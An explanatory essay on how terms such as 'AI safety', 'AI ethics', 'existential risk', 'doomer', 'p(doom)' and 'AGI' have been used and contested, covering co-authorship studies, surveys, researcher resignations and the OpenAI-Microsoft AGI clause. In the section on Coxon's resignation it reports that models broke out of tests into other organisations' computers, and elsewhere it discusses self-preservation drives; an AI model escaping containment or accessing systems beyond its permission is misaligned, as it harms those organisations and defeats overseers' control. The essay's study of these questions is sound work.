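In December 2025, Dani Roytburg and Beck Miller tried to measure how separate the two communities were. For *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, they gathered 102,329 papers from twelve conferences held between 2020 and 2025. They searched these for 114 keywords typical of safety research, such as "reward hacking", and 102 typical of ethics research. A language model then removed papers that were not about either subject, which left 6,442 papers by 20,690 people.

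Roytburg and Miller counted a paper as pure safety if it matched only safety keywords and as pure ethics if it matched only ethics keywords. They found 2,874 pure safety papers, 2,959 pure ethics papers, and 609 that mixed the two. They then labeled each researcher based on their papers and mapped who had written papers together, leaving out anyone with only one paper. 83.1% of collaborations were between people in the same community, compared with roughly half if people had chosen co-authors at random.

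The method itself produces some of that separation. When two people write a safety paper together, both move towards the "safety" label. Someone with only pure safety papers cannot have a co-author with only pure ethics papers, because their joint paper would have to be purely safety and purely ethics at once.

The study also does not make clear how it classified researchers who did both kinds of work, who made up 51% of the 4,564 people with at least two papers. It reports that 73.5% of collaborations involving a safety researcher stayed within safety, and 68.2% of those involving an ethics researcher stayed within ethics. These figures give an overall within-field share of 83.1% if, out of every 1,000 collaborations, 469 are within safety, 362 within ethics and 169 between them, which leaves no room for a third group. Roytburg and Miller therefore seem to have assigned people with mixed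 records to whichever side they leaned towards, which makes the division look sharper than it is.

Roytburg and Miller describe the links between the communities as fragile because the best-connected 1% of researchers lay on 58.0% of the shortest routes from one side to the other. But when they shuffled the labels at random, the figure was still 52.9%. Most of the dependence on a few people arises because some researchers write many papers with many colleagues, as in most fields.

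Distance in the co-authorship network gives better evidence of separation. Five or fewer co-author links connected 16.9% of pairs of one safety and one ethics researcher, compared with 21.5% when the labels were random. The communities are probably somewhat separate, though less so than 83.1% suggests.

A co-authorship network like this one cannot show whether the words "ethics" and "safety" caused the separation. People usually write papers with colleagues who work on the same problem, so specialists in translation and in computer vision would form clusters too. The study did not compare safety and ethics with any other pair of subjects, and its data begin in 2020, when both names were well established. Roytburg and Miller also point out that people can read and use each other's work without writing together. A stronger test would follow a company that put its ethics and safety teams under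 one name without changing their staff, tasks or budgets, and check whether the teams began to write more papers together.

### How much "AI safety" should cover

Harding and Kirk-Giannini want laboratories to stop having separate "ethics" and "safety" teams. They argue that "AI safety" should mean work against any harm from AI, on the grounds that a good definition should explain what connects the research people already call AI safety and should help to reduce harm.

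They think a definition of safety limited to future catastrophes separates problems that have the same cause. A language model produces both bomb-making instructions and hate speech because it learned from text containing them. Much of the best-known safety research, such as work on what happens inside a model when it answers a question, also concerns existing systems and applies to both small and large harms.

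Harding and Kirk-Giannini apply the test of usefulness by comparing imaginary research communities. One chooses projects by how much harm of any kind they would prevent. Another considers only catastrophes from future AI, and so turns away some projects and experts that could have helped. It also has to assume that people can learn something about future models from experiments on today's. If two teams did the same experiment, only the one that already believed in the catastrophe would present it as safety research.

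They expect critics to object that catastrophes would get less attention in the broader community. They reply that work on catastrophes would lose only its automatic priority, and would still come first whenever it prevented the most harm. If it usually did not prevent the most harm, they would conclude that the narrow community had been making people less safe.

This reply assumes that the broader community can judge how much harm a project will prevent. Harding and Kirk-Giannini say that research on existing systems is much easier to do and to assess. A funding committee that has to show results will be tempted to choose that research even when the larger danger lies elsewhere, because it is hard to show that a catastrophe was prevented. A field with a narrow purpose protects work that would otherwise lose funding only because its benefits are hard to demonstrate. Medicine, similarly, has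 specialists in rare diseases even though its general aim is to reduce illness.

A narrow use of the term also makes it easier to notice when nobody is working on the problem it names. Harding and Kirk-Giannini worry, however, that companies could talk about distant catastrophes while resisting regulation of the harms they cause now. The broad definition raises the opposite worry, that the term will be diluted. Using "AI safety" for the whole field and "AI existential safety" for the part concerned with existential risk would address both worries reasonably well, if people could be persuaded to use the longer term.

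The broad definition would not cover all of AI ethics either. Harding and Kirk-Giannini accept that questions about justice, or about who has the right to exercise power through AI, are often not about reducing harm. For example, a person may be entitled to know why a bank's software refused them a loan, even if the explanation prevents no future mistake. Researchers who work on such questions would still need another name for their field.

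### Alliances and a missing quadrant

By 2026 some groups were working together without settling their disputes over terms. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) won support from the Future of Life Institute and the campaign group Pause AI, but also from the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and the Congress of Christian Leaders. The term "pro-human" belonged to neither the ethics camp nor the safety camp, which may have helped. *Pacing the Frontier* (July 2026), signed by 1,171 employees of leading AI companies, asked the US government to help develop ways to slow automated AI research. The signatories included Laura Weidinger, whose work on the ethical and social risks of language models the 2023 letter had cited alongside "Stochastic Parrots".

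In September, Fight for the Future's *Don't trust the AI bros. But take the danger of AI seriously* (2026) demanded regulation that would hold companies accountable for harm they had already done and prevent future harm. The group had campaigned for years against AI in surveillance and warfare. It distrusted the AI companies' leaders as much as Gebru and her colleagues did, but believed them when they said their technology was dangerous.

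In *Six Problems With Talking About the “Ethical” or “Responsible” Use of “AI”*, Bender and Muldowney (2026) called it an "untenable middle ground" to acknowledge the harms of AI and still leave room for using it ethically. Bender is one of the best-known members of what people call the AI ethics camp, so the word "ethical" no longer reliably describes what that camp's members want.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, tried to replace the division into two camps with a chart. Its axes show how seriously people take AI's power to transform society and how seriously they take the bottlenecks, such as laws, habits and slow organisations, that delay its effects.

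Kapoor and colleagues place many AI company leaders in the quadrant of people who take AI's power seriously but not the bottlenecks, and call this view "technological determinism". They put some of the industry's strongest critics there too, because both groups expect superintelligence to overcome every obstacle. The opposite quadrant holds people who see the bottlenecks clearly but want to protect existing professions and institutions from change. Kapoor and colleagues place themselves among those who take both the power and the bottlenecks seriously, a quadrant they consider neglected but not empty.

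Kapoor and colleagues use medicine to illustrate how their view differs from two others. A determinist predicts that superintelligence will soon cure nearly every disease. A defender of existing institutions replies that clinical trials take years, and often stops there. Kapoor and colleagues want to go on to ask whether people could speed up the trials without making them less safe. They also want society to become more resilient to AI's harms instead of relying mainly on alignment.

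Narayanan and Kapoor had set out much of this view in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They compared AI to electricity and the internet, and opposed treating it as something like a separate species. Both had also signed the FAccT statement in 2023. The chart does improve on "near-term" and "long-term", because it describes what people expect to happen without flattering or insulting their foresight.

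But the argument that AI will spread slowly works better for benefits than for dangers. A new drug has to pass through trials, regulators and hospitals before it helps anyone, while a machine that had escaped its makers' control could do harm without anyone's approval. Someone could therefore agree with Kapoor and colleagues that cures will spread slowly and still want to slow the development of AI. The chart also has no axis for who gets hurt, which was the main concern of "Stochastic Parrots". "Stochastic Parrots" treats existing institutions as a source of injustice, so it fits poorly alongside views that favour preserving them.

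## "Existential risk", "extinction" and "doomer" in public debate, 2002 to 2026

People who accused safety researchers of ignoring present harms often called "existential risk" a distraction. Bostrom (2002) defined the term in *Existential Risks* as anything that might wipe out humanity or "destroy the potential of Earth-originating intelligent life", but most people who heard the term had never read this definition.

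The second half of this definition covers disasters that people survive. Bostrom divided existential risks into four kinds, and intelligent life ends suddenly only in the first, which he called "bangs". In a "crunch", human life continues but never develops into "posthumanity", the far more capable form of life that transhumanists hoped for. Someone with no wish to become posthuman could reasonably ask why a crunch belongs in the same category as everybody dying.

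"Existential risk" and "extinction" were easy to confuse, even in conversation with Bostrom. In March 2012 the journalist Ross Andersen asked him how people might bring about their own extinction. Bostrom listed the biggest existential risks, then explained that some "are not extinction risks", such as a permanent worldwide totalitarian state (Andersen 2012). The interview ran under a headline about human extinction.

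"Existential" also has a looser everyday sense, as when a firm close to bankruptcy is said to face an existential threat. Mok wrote in *What the Past Tumultuous Week in AI Safety is All About* (2026) that the financial and political pressures on the heads of AI companies were "just as existential to them" as the danger of human extinction.

Few journalists knew the term when Cambridge University announced its Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in November 2012. Its founders wanted to study several dangers, including AI, biotechnology and climate change. BBC News headlined its story "Risk of robot uprising wiping out human race to be studied", while the Associated Press used "Cambridge to study technology's risks to humans". Both had to replace the centre's term with words readers would understand, and the BBC's choice made the subject sound like a film plot two years before Musk and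 Hawking gave their warnings.

### A statement of one sentence

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that avoided the word "existential". It read: "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside other ..."

Hinton and Bengio signed the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction risk. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic also signed, though none of the three had signed the pause letter two months earlier. Another signatory was Eric Horvitz, who had chaired the sceptical AAAI panel in 2009. Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, told The New York Times that a long list of proposals would have diluted the message.

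The 2023 statement leaves out how AI might cause extinction, how likely this is, when it might happen and what anyone should do about it. People could therefore sign it whether they put the chance at 1% or 50%, and whether they wanted to halt AI or were racing to build it. The 2015 letter had also attracted people who disagreed with one another, but it did so by leaving out the word "extinction". Nobody could sign the 2023 statement while thinking that extinction from AI was nonsense, so a signature on it is much better evidence of what the signer believed. It is no better evidence of what the signer would do, since the three companies went on building more powerful models.

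The comparison with pandemics and nuclear war was shrewd. Governments already have agencies and treaties for both, and nobody finds it odd when people work on them. By writing "alongside", the signers also avoided asking anyone to take money away from either. But people have lived through pandemics and seen what nuclear weapons do to a city, while nobody has seen an AI take over anything larger than a computer network. The comparison shows how seriously the signers took the danger, but it gives readers who doubt the danger no reason to agree.

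In June *Nature*'s editors urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday" when AI posed risks today. The philosopher Huw Price, one of the founders of the Cambridge centre, replied in *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) that this ignored a basic principle of risk management: the worse an outcome would be, the more improbable it has to be before people can safely ignore it. To dismiss extinction, the editors needed to argue that it was extremely unlikely, not point to other problems. Price is right about the principle, but it applies to any imaginable catastrophe. People who warn of one still have to show that its probability is more than negligible, and the statement was too short to make that case.

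### Whether the warnings are hype

Some of the statement's signers were selling AI, and many people suspected it was a sales pitch. Warning that a product is dangerously powerful might raise the value of the company selling it. It might also frighten governments into passing rules that only the largest companies can afford to follow. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) reported that critics were making both charges against Anthropic and OpenAI. Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, complained that presenting AI as a choice between apocalypse and redemption leaves out data centres and AI weapons, while executives get very rich.

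Warnings about existential risk from AI predate the companies' products. Bostrom published his definition of existential risk thirteen years before OpenAI was founded, and the Singularity Institute was not selling a chatbot in 2010. The company leaders' own early warnings are harder to separate from commercial interests. Wright (2026), in *The Doomsday Warnings AI CEOs Gave When They First Founded Their Companies*, recalled that Sam Altman said AI could "lead to the end of the world" shortly before co-founding OpenAI. Altman had no product to promote at the time, but he added that there would be great companies in the meantime.

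*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025), a philosophical analysis, considers the charge that talk of extinction distracts people from the harm AI is doing now. One version of the charge works only if the talk increases investment in AI and that investment causes the distraction. The paper offers a simpler explanation for the link between talk and investment, that ChatGPT made people want to invest in AI and also made some of them more afraid of it. It concedes that executives who resist regulation while promising to regulate themselves could well draw attention away from present harms.

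Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 with a warning that AI could kill everyone, had an unusually good answer to the charge of hype. He told Axios (*Scoop*, 2026) that he had left two months before any of his shares in the company would have vested, and so had nothing to gain by "juicing up Anthropic's valuation". He also claimed that many executives and senior researchers soften their language in the press "to sound sensible". If so, their public warnings are milder than their private ones, the opposite of hype. Outsiders cannot easily check what people say in private, but Axios's reporters had been talking with dozens of insiders for months and found them "increasingly spooked".

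By then the warnings were also doing the companies some harm. On 12 September 2026 Altman said that OpenAI would not sell shares to the public that year, because it had too much safety work to do. The companies could still be acting out of self-interest, since a sincere warning can be good for business and a company that expects regulation has good reason to help write it. Suspicion of their motives is most useful when an executive recommends a particular law, and much less useful for deciding whether AI could kill people, since that does not depend on who profits from saying so.

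### "p(doom)", "doomer" and "accelerationist"

As the argument spread, people began to ask one another for their "p(doom)", the probability they gave to an AI catastrophe. People who already worried about AI had adopted the term half as a joke, from the mathematical notation P(A) for the probability of an event A. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) gives the extremes among well-known researchers as 99% for Roman Yampolskiy and effectively zero for Yann LeCun.

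A "p(doom)" figure looks exact, but people rarely say what counts as doom or by when. In 2022 AI Impacts asked machine learning researchers how likely it was that advances in AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power for humanity. The median answer was 5%. Other respondents, chosen at random, were asked how likely the same outcomes were to result from people failing to control advanced AI, and their median was 10%. The second question covered only some of the cases included in the first, so its answer should have been no higher. Either the two groups happened to differ, or mentioning loss of control made the danger easier to picture.

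Four years later Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, wrote that he thought the chance of AI killing all humans was "greater than 10 percent within the next decade" (Nolan 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*). Nolan called the survey's 10% "close to" this figure. The two forecasts were quite different, though Bostrom's wide definition made them seem to agree. Hubinger's estimate was for everyone dying within ten years, while the survey had set no deadline and had included outcomes that people would survive.

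"Doomer" is a name for someone who thinks the existential risk from AI is high, or sometimes merely non-negligible. The term earlier described people who expected oil shortages or climate change to end civilisation. In the AI debate, people who thought the danger was exaggerated used it most, and journalists picked it up from them. In 2023 Kevin Roose of The New York Times called Anthropic "the white-hot center of AI doomerism". Newton (2026) recalled the phrase in *The AI safety vibe shift* and added that, until recently, people had mostly made fun of the company for its doomerism.

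"Accelerationists" want AI to advance faster. Some of them chose the name, calling their movement "effective accelerationism", while others got it from their opponents.

Calling someone a "doomer" labels the person without addressing their claim. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 10% thinks survival is nine times as likely, but may still be called a doomer, which gives listeners a reason not to ask where the 10% came from. People who warn about AI risk also label their critics. *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers* (Futrelle, 2026) borrowed "deniers" from the climate debate, where it refers to people who reject measurements that scientists have already made. Nobody has comparable measurements of the risk of extinction from AI, so a person can doubt that risk without rejecting any measurements.

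The labels also poorly describe people whose views fall in between. Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, considers complete extinction too unlikely to be worth discussing, but takes seriously the possibility that AI could help someone attack critical infrastructure or cause a biological disaster. He complains that people use "existential risks" to mean very different things. He credited Hubinger with at least being clear.

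### What surveys and experiments have found

Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested whether stories about extinction make people care less about harm that AI is already doing. In the three experiments in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, about 10,800 people in the United States and Britain read news headlines. Some read about AI as a catastrophic danger, others about its present effects on society, and others about its benefits. The catastrophic headlines made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about bias, misinformation or lost jobs. Respondents worried much more about these present harms than about extinction, whichever headlines they had read.

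This is strong evidence against the idea that a reader has a fixed amount of worry to divide up, but weaker evidence about institutions. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a research review, notes that the result does not show what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

Hoes announced that people put current threats ahead of "sci-fi doom". *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a post on LessWrong, accepts the finding but calls that phrase "totally inappropriate". But the phrase suggests that the researchers had no wish to help the people who warn of extinction, which makes a result that favours those people more convincing.

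Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, argued that campaigns about existential risk had not produced lasting public pressure. They suggested that people avoid thinking about death, find exponential growth hard to imagine and cannot connect extinction with their own lives. After testing messages on 1,063 respondents, they recommended talking about nearer harms such as lost jobs, damaged relationships and poor mental health. The researchers work for organisations that run or advise campaigns, which gave them experience of the problem but also a professional interest in finding a message that works. A campaign that wins support by talking about jobs may also lead to laws that protect jobs but do little to prevent extinction.

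Field surveyed experts instead of the public. He emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had written machine learning papers, and 111 replied. He asked how well they knew the term "instrumental convergence", the tendency of a capable system to pursue the same intermediate goals, such as staying switched on, almost whatever its final goal is. This idea underlies the Singularity Institute's 2010 argument about resources. Field writes in his abstract that only 21% "had heard of" the term, but his results show that 21% knew it well or fairly well. Another 63% had never heard of it or had only heard of it.

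Respondents who knew AI safety terms tended to be more worried. Among those who knew the term "scalable oversight" well, 15% agreed that people can always turn off a badly behaved AI, compared with 41% of the rest. Field suggests that some scepticism comes from unfamiliarity with the research more than from disagreement with it. The evidence for this is thin. The correlation between knowing the term "instrumental convergence" and rejecting the view that catastrophic risks are overstated was only 0.23, so one accounts for about 5% of the variation in the other. Worry could also lead people to read the literature, which would produce the same correlation. Most of the safety researchers in the sample came from a fellowship in which Field took part.

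The survey also shows that familiarity with a term can reveal little about what someone thinks. Only 21% knew "instrumental convergence" well, but 51% agreed that drives for self-preservation and control would emerge in sufficiently advanced AI, which is much the same idea in ordinary words. And 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, while 43% thought people generally overstated those risks. A person can hold both opinions, but a headline writer could cite the first figure to report that experts were worried, or the second to report that they were not.

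Field then randomly gave each respondent one of four texts. Three warned about powerful technology, and the fourth was a magazine article that did not mention AGI or existential risk. None of them changed opinions by a statistically significant amount, but only 87 people remained at that stage, about 22 per text, so only a large effect would have been detectable. One respondent complained that a text resembled Kurzweil's extrapolations from Moore's law. The comparison was fair, because the respondent was objecting to a forecast of improvements by orders of magnitude within a set number of years. The AI researcher of 2012 had made the same complaint about a summary that contained no such extrapolation.

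None of these studies isolates the effect of choosing "existential", "catastrophic" or "extinction". To do that, a study would have to randomly assign people to read versions of a sentence that differ only in that word. Hoes and Gilardi compared different stories, and Field's texts differed in author, argument and tone. The AI Impacts survey comes closest, but its two questions described different events.

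### Coxon's resignation

On 8 September 2026 Coxon, a 27-year-old who had spent three years at Anthropic and OpenAI, announced on X that he had left Anthropic. He wrote that both companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". Hubinger replied the same evening that Coxon was right and that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. *AISN #81*, an issue of the Center for AI Safety's newsletter (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026), described a surge of public attention to AI risk, which grew a few days later when the heads of the leading companies called for slower development.

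Researchers had left AI companies with similar warnings before. Lichtenberg (2026) collected audience figures for two of them in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, and Mok reproduced the later posts with their view counts as of about 17 September.

| Date | Who | Words | Views |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Jan Leike, leaving OpenAI | Safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" | 6.1 million |
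| February 2026 | Mrinank Sharma, leaving Anthropic | "the world is in peril" | about 1 million in two days |
| September 2026 | Coxon, first post | "gambling with our lives" | 172 million |
| September 2026 | Coxon, second post | AI "could kill us all by the end of the decade" | 26.6 million |
| September 2026 | Hubinger, replying | AI "could kill all humans" | 42.7 million |

Coxon wrote more plainly than his predecessors. Leike's complaint could have been about almost any company, and Landymore, in *Anthropic Researcher Quits in Cryptic Public Letter*, described Sharma's letter as "poetry-laden". But Coxon's first post, the one most people saw, does not mention extinction or existential risk, so the word "extinction" did not draw the initial attention. The post that does say AI could kill everyone had less than a sixth as many views. This doesn't show that the blunter wording put people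 off, because later posts in a thread usually get fewer views.

Seniority cannot explain the difference either. Hinton, who was far better known, had left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the danger, and he gave odds of 10% to 20%. Unlike Hinton, Coxon had colleagues still at the company who publicly confirmed what he had said. Besides Hubinger, these included Samuel Marks, who leads another research team at Anthropic and wrote that more senior employees tended to be more worried. Coxon had also given up money to leave, which made it harder to dismiss him as a salesman.

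Events over the summer had made the public more receptive. In July OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that their models had broken out of tests and into other organisations' computers. Huamani (2026) discussed those incidents alongside the resignation in her Associated Press report, *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development*. People had also turned against the industry for reasons unrelated to extinction. According to Lichtenberg, several polls found that majorities began to oppose data centres in February and March 2026, and by September at least 71% of Americans opposed having one nearby. Sharma had resigned just as opinion was turning. In August, scepticism about AI had reached a new high in a Pew survey, according to Tangermann (2026) in *The AI Industry Has Fumbled Its Public Image So Badly*.

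Opinion polls don't show how much fear Coxon's resignation added. In October 2025, eleven months before the resignation, 53% of 1,770 American adults had already told YouGov that AI was somewhat or very likely to destroy humanity, according to SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026). A week after Coxon's post, The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reported that about two-thirds of Americans in a new poll saw at least a moderate risk of this. The second figure is higher, but saying there is a moderate risk is a weaker claim than saying that AI is likely to destroy humanity.

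Hubinger provides the best comparison, because he had been saying much the same thing for years. Newton quotes a 2022 talk in which Hubinger guessed that an AI system, once it thought it could kill people, "just murders us". Hardly anyone outside the field noticed, but four years later more than 40 million people saw him repeat the claim. By then his employer had become one of the most valuable companies in the world, and its models had broken into other organisations. His wording had not become much blunter, which suggests that events did more than vocabulary to win him an audience.

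Coxon's post also spread partly through planning and luck. Lambert notes that Coxon had arranged an exclusive story with The Wall Street Journal before he posted, and that Daniel Kokotajlo, another former OpenAI researcher who warns about AI, appeared on Joe Rogan's podcast the same day. Lambert doubts that anyone involved expected the result. Lichtenberg adds that once a post spreads widely enough, people start to believe it partly because they keep seeing it. This can happen to a true warning as easily as to a false one, so 172 million views are not evidence that Coxon was more likely to be right than Sharma.

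## "AGI" as a research label, a company goal and a contract term, 1997 to 2026

Coxon's warning that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade assumes that machines will be much more capable by then. People usually discuss this by asking when "AGI" will arrive, and the answer depends heavily on what they mean by it. Since 1997 they have used the term for a machine that could replace people in war, for an unfashionable research programme and for OpenAI's purpose as a company. For several years it also referred to an event that would end some of Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology.

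### A term invented twice

The earliest known use of the term is in *Nanotechnology and International Security* (Gubrud, 1997), a draft of a talk that warned that two technologies could set off an uncontrollable arms race. One was molecular manufacturing, in which tiny machines would build things, including copies of themselves, from individual molecules. The other was "advanced artificial general intelligence". Gubrud, who was at the University of Maryland, defined this as AI, conscious or not, that rivals or surpasses the human brain "in complexity and speed", can reason with general knowledge, and can do the work of a human mind in almost any part of industry or war.

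Gubrud was mainly thinking about labour. During the Cold War, the need for people had limited how fast countries could build weapons, because people get tired, make mistakes and sometimes refuse to fight. A machine that replaced them could be copied "without a 20-year educational process", and a fully automated war industry would obey orders at once. Every country would then fear starting late. He knew Vinge's essay and the argument that machines might escape human control, but he was even more frightened of a superhuman technology "committed to warfare and divided against itself".

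Hardly anyone picked up the term from Gubrud. Around 2002, Ben Goertzel was editing a book about AI with broad, human-level abilities. He recalls in MIRI's *Ben Goertzel on AGI as a Field* (2013) that the working title was "Real AI", which he knew was "too edgy" because AI with narrower abilities is real too. He emailed friends for suggestions, and Shane Legg, who had once worked for him and later co-founded DeepMind, proposed "Artificial General Intelligence". Goertzel thought it lacked "pizazz" but heard nothing better. He learned only later that Gubrud had already used the term.

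The term "AI" was not specific enough, because most AI researchers were building systems for one task, such as playing chess. Kurzweil called the more ambitious kind "strong AI". In *Who coined the term “AGI”?*, Goertzel objects that this name implied everyone else's systems were "weak", which seemed unfair to the makers of the chess computer Deep Blue. He also objects that philosophers already used "strong AI" for the claim that a machine which behaves as if it has a mind really has one. "AGI" had the advantage of recalling the *g factor*, psychologists' name for the general ability that IQ tests are meant to measure. But Goertzel found fault with all three of its words, because "artificial" suggested a tool, no real mind is completely general, and nobody has a clear definition of intelligence.

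*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) notes that, somewhat surprisingly, AI researchers have argued about general intelligence largely without using psychologists' research on how to measure it in people.

Mainstream researchers avoided the subject before it was called AGI. In Musser's *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, a Scientific American article from September 2026, Goertzel says that in the 1990s, after AI had failed to live up to earlier promises, "people thought you were a nutcase" if you talked about building thinking machines. The new name did not end the embarrassment at once. An account on the website of SPE, a society of petroleum engineers, describes Demis Hassabis, another founder of DeepMind, on a stage by San Francisco Bay in August 2010, starting to say what he wanted to build, stalling, and then saying "AGI". He was speaking to a very friendly audience at the Singularity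 Summit.

### The OpenAI Charter

OpenAI's charter, published in April 2018, made it the company's mission to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity. It defined AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work".

This definition replaced a question about minds with one about work, which is easier to observe. But "most" could refer to the number of jobs, the hours people spend on them or the wages they earn. The definition also seems to include physical work, so a company might need very good robots before it had AGI. Fortune (2025) paraphrased it as "cognitive tasks", which left out the physical work of cooks, nurses and builders and made AGI much easier to reach. OpenAI has also varied its definition. Its *Our vision for the future of AGI* describes AGI as AI systems that are "generally smarter than humans", which is roughly how The Next Web's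 *The AI company Elon Musk co-founded intends to create machines* (2018) explained the Charter.

The Charter also warned, much as Gubrud had, of a "competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions". OpenAI promised to stop competing with, and start helping, any project that shared its values, took safety seriously and came close to AGI first. A typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". Anyone who wanted to hold OpenAI to this promise would have to settle what AGI was and then show that a rival was close to it.

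### The Microsoft clause

The definition became part of a commercial contract in July 2019, when Microsoft invested in OpenAI. The programmer Simon Willison later collected the successive versions of their agreement in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (2026). OpenAI licensed some of its "pre-AGI technologies" to Microsoft, whose commercial rights would lapse once OpenAI achieved AGI. This suited an organisation that claimed a duty to humanity, because investors could profit from the earlier technologies without owning AGI itself. The contract stayed secret until May 2026, when it became an exhibit in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. *Microsoft and OpenAI’s definition of AGI was just revealed* (techyes, 2026) quotes the contract's definition, which is the Charter's reworded in the singular.

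A contract needs a more concrete definition of AGI. In December 2024 the news site The Information reported on documents that OpenAI had given investors. The documents described a 2023 agreement under which OpenAI would have achieved AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. The Decoder said this added to the definition in OpenAI's Charter rather than replacing it, and noted that OpenAI did not expect its first annual profit until 2029.

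The threshold made sense as protection for investors, who would be close to their promised return before losing anything, but it is a strange test of intelligence. A company could make $100 billion from advertisements beside an ordinary chatbot, and might make nothing if it gave away a machine better than any human scientist.

Under the clause, OpenAI would gain financially by declaring AGI early, and Microsoft would gain if nobody ever did. According to Fortune, OpenAI alone could decide whether AGI had been achieved, and Microsoft reportedly feared a premature declaration. OpenAI's sole discretion is hard to reconcile with a $100 billion threshold, unless the contract contained more than one test. Futurism, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported that Altman thought OpenAI was close to being able to declare AGI, while Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, doubted that anyone could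 achieve it. These views matched their companies' financial interests, though both men may have been sincere.

On 28 October 2025 OpenAI and Microsoft revised their agreement. OpenAI (2025) announced that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI. Microsoft would keep its rights to models and products, including any that came after AGI, until 2032. Its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would end when the panel verified AGI or in 2030, whichever came first. OpenAI would keep paying Microsoft a share of its revenue until the panel verified AGI. In the announcement, OpenAI did not name the experts or say what test they would use.

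Six months later the companies stopped tying the payments to AGI. On 27 April 2026 Microsoft (2026) announced that OpenAI would pay its revenue share through 2030, up to a fixed total, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". GeekWire, citing The Information, gives the total as $38 billion. Microsoft's licence would still run to 2032 but would no longer be exclusive. Willison and The Verge both concluded that the AGI clause was dead.

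The day before, OpenAI had published a new statement of its principles, *Our principles* (Altman, 2026). It mentions AGI twice without defining it, while the much shorter Charter mentions it twelve times. Altman expects periods of collaboration with "other AGI efforts" but does not repeat the Charter's promise to stop competing with one. heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) described the change as a shift from a future AGI to present questions of power.

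OpenAI still used the word. When it released GPT-6 Astra that September, its president, Greg Brockman, spoke of "the AGI era" and said, "For me personally, I do think we're there". Jensen Huang, the head of the chip maker Nvidia, said that "AGI has arrived". The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither man gave a definition or a test. A year earlier, a formal declaration of AGI by OpenAI could have cost Microsoft a great deal of money, but by September, calling a model AGI no longer affected what either company owed the other.

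### Levels and scores

Researchers were meanwhile trying to make the term measurable. In "Levels of AGI" (2023), Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind replaced the single threshold with a grid. It separates how many kinds of task a system can do from how well it does them, so a chess program can be superhuman but narrow. For general systems, the grid considers a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills, and has five levels:

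- **Emerging.** The system is as good as an unskilled person, or somewhat better.
- **Competent.** It is at least as good as the median skilled adult.
- **Expert.** It is at least as good as the 90th percentile of skilled adults.
- **Virtuoso.** It reaches the 99th percentile.
- **Superhuman.** It outperforms everyone.

Morris and colleagues put the ChatGPT of 2023 at the lowest of these levels, which they called "Emerging AGI". Even this careful scheme has been misread. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* says that it placed no existing system at any level of genuine AGI. The mistake is understandable, because few people would use "AGI" for something only as good as an unskilled person.

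*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) kept the single threshold. It defined AGI as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. It measured this with ten abilities drawn from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a leading psychological theory of human intelligence: general knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics, reasoning, working memory, storing long-term memories, retrieving them, vision, hearing and speed. Each ability contributes up to 10 percentage points to the total score, and 100% is AGI.

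GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%. The breakdown of the scores matters more than the totals. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, but both models scored zero for storing long-term memories.

Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, called this a major improvement on narrower tests but objected to the equal weights. A system that cannot retain anything new from one session to the next could score 90% on this scale, but it is questionable whether such a system should count as generally intelligent, however fast it is. The scale also stops at the level of an educated adult, so a system would get no extra credit for proving theorems beyond the ability of any mathematician.

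| Definition | Standard of comparison | When a system counts as AGI |
|---|---|---|
| Gubrud, 1997 | The human brain | When it can do the work of a human mind in almost any part of industry or war |
| OpenAI's Charter, 2018 | People at work | When it outperforms them at most economically valuable work |
| Microsoft agreement of 2023, as reported | Returns promised to investors | When it can also generate about $100 billion in profit |
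| "Levels of AGI", 2023 | Skilled adults, on non-physical tasks | By degrees, from "Emerging" to "Superhuman" |
| Hendrycks and colleagues, 2025 | A well-educated adult | When it scores 100% across ten abilities |

A machine could meet one of these definitions and fail another. An AI that matched a well-educated adult in every respect might not meet the Charter's definition, because most well-educated adults cannot do most skilled jobs. Another AI might use outside notes to do those jobs better than people, and still score zero for long-term memory.

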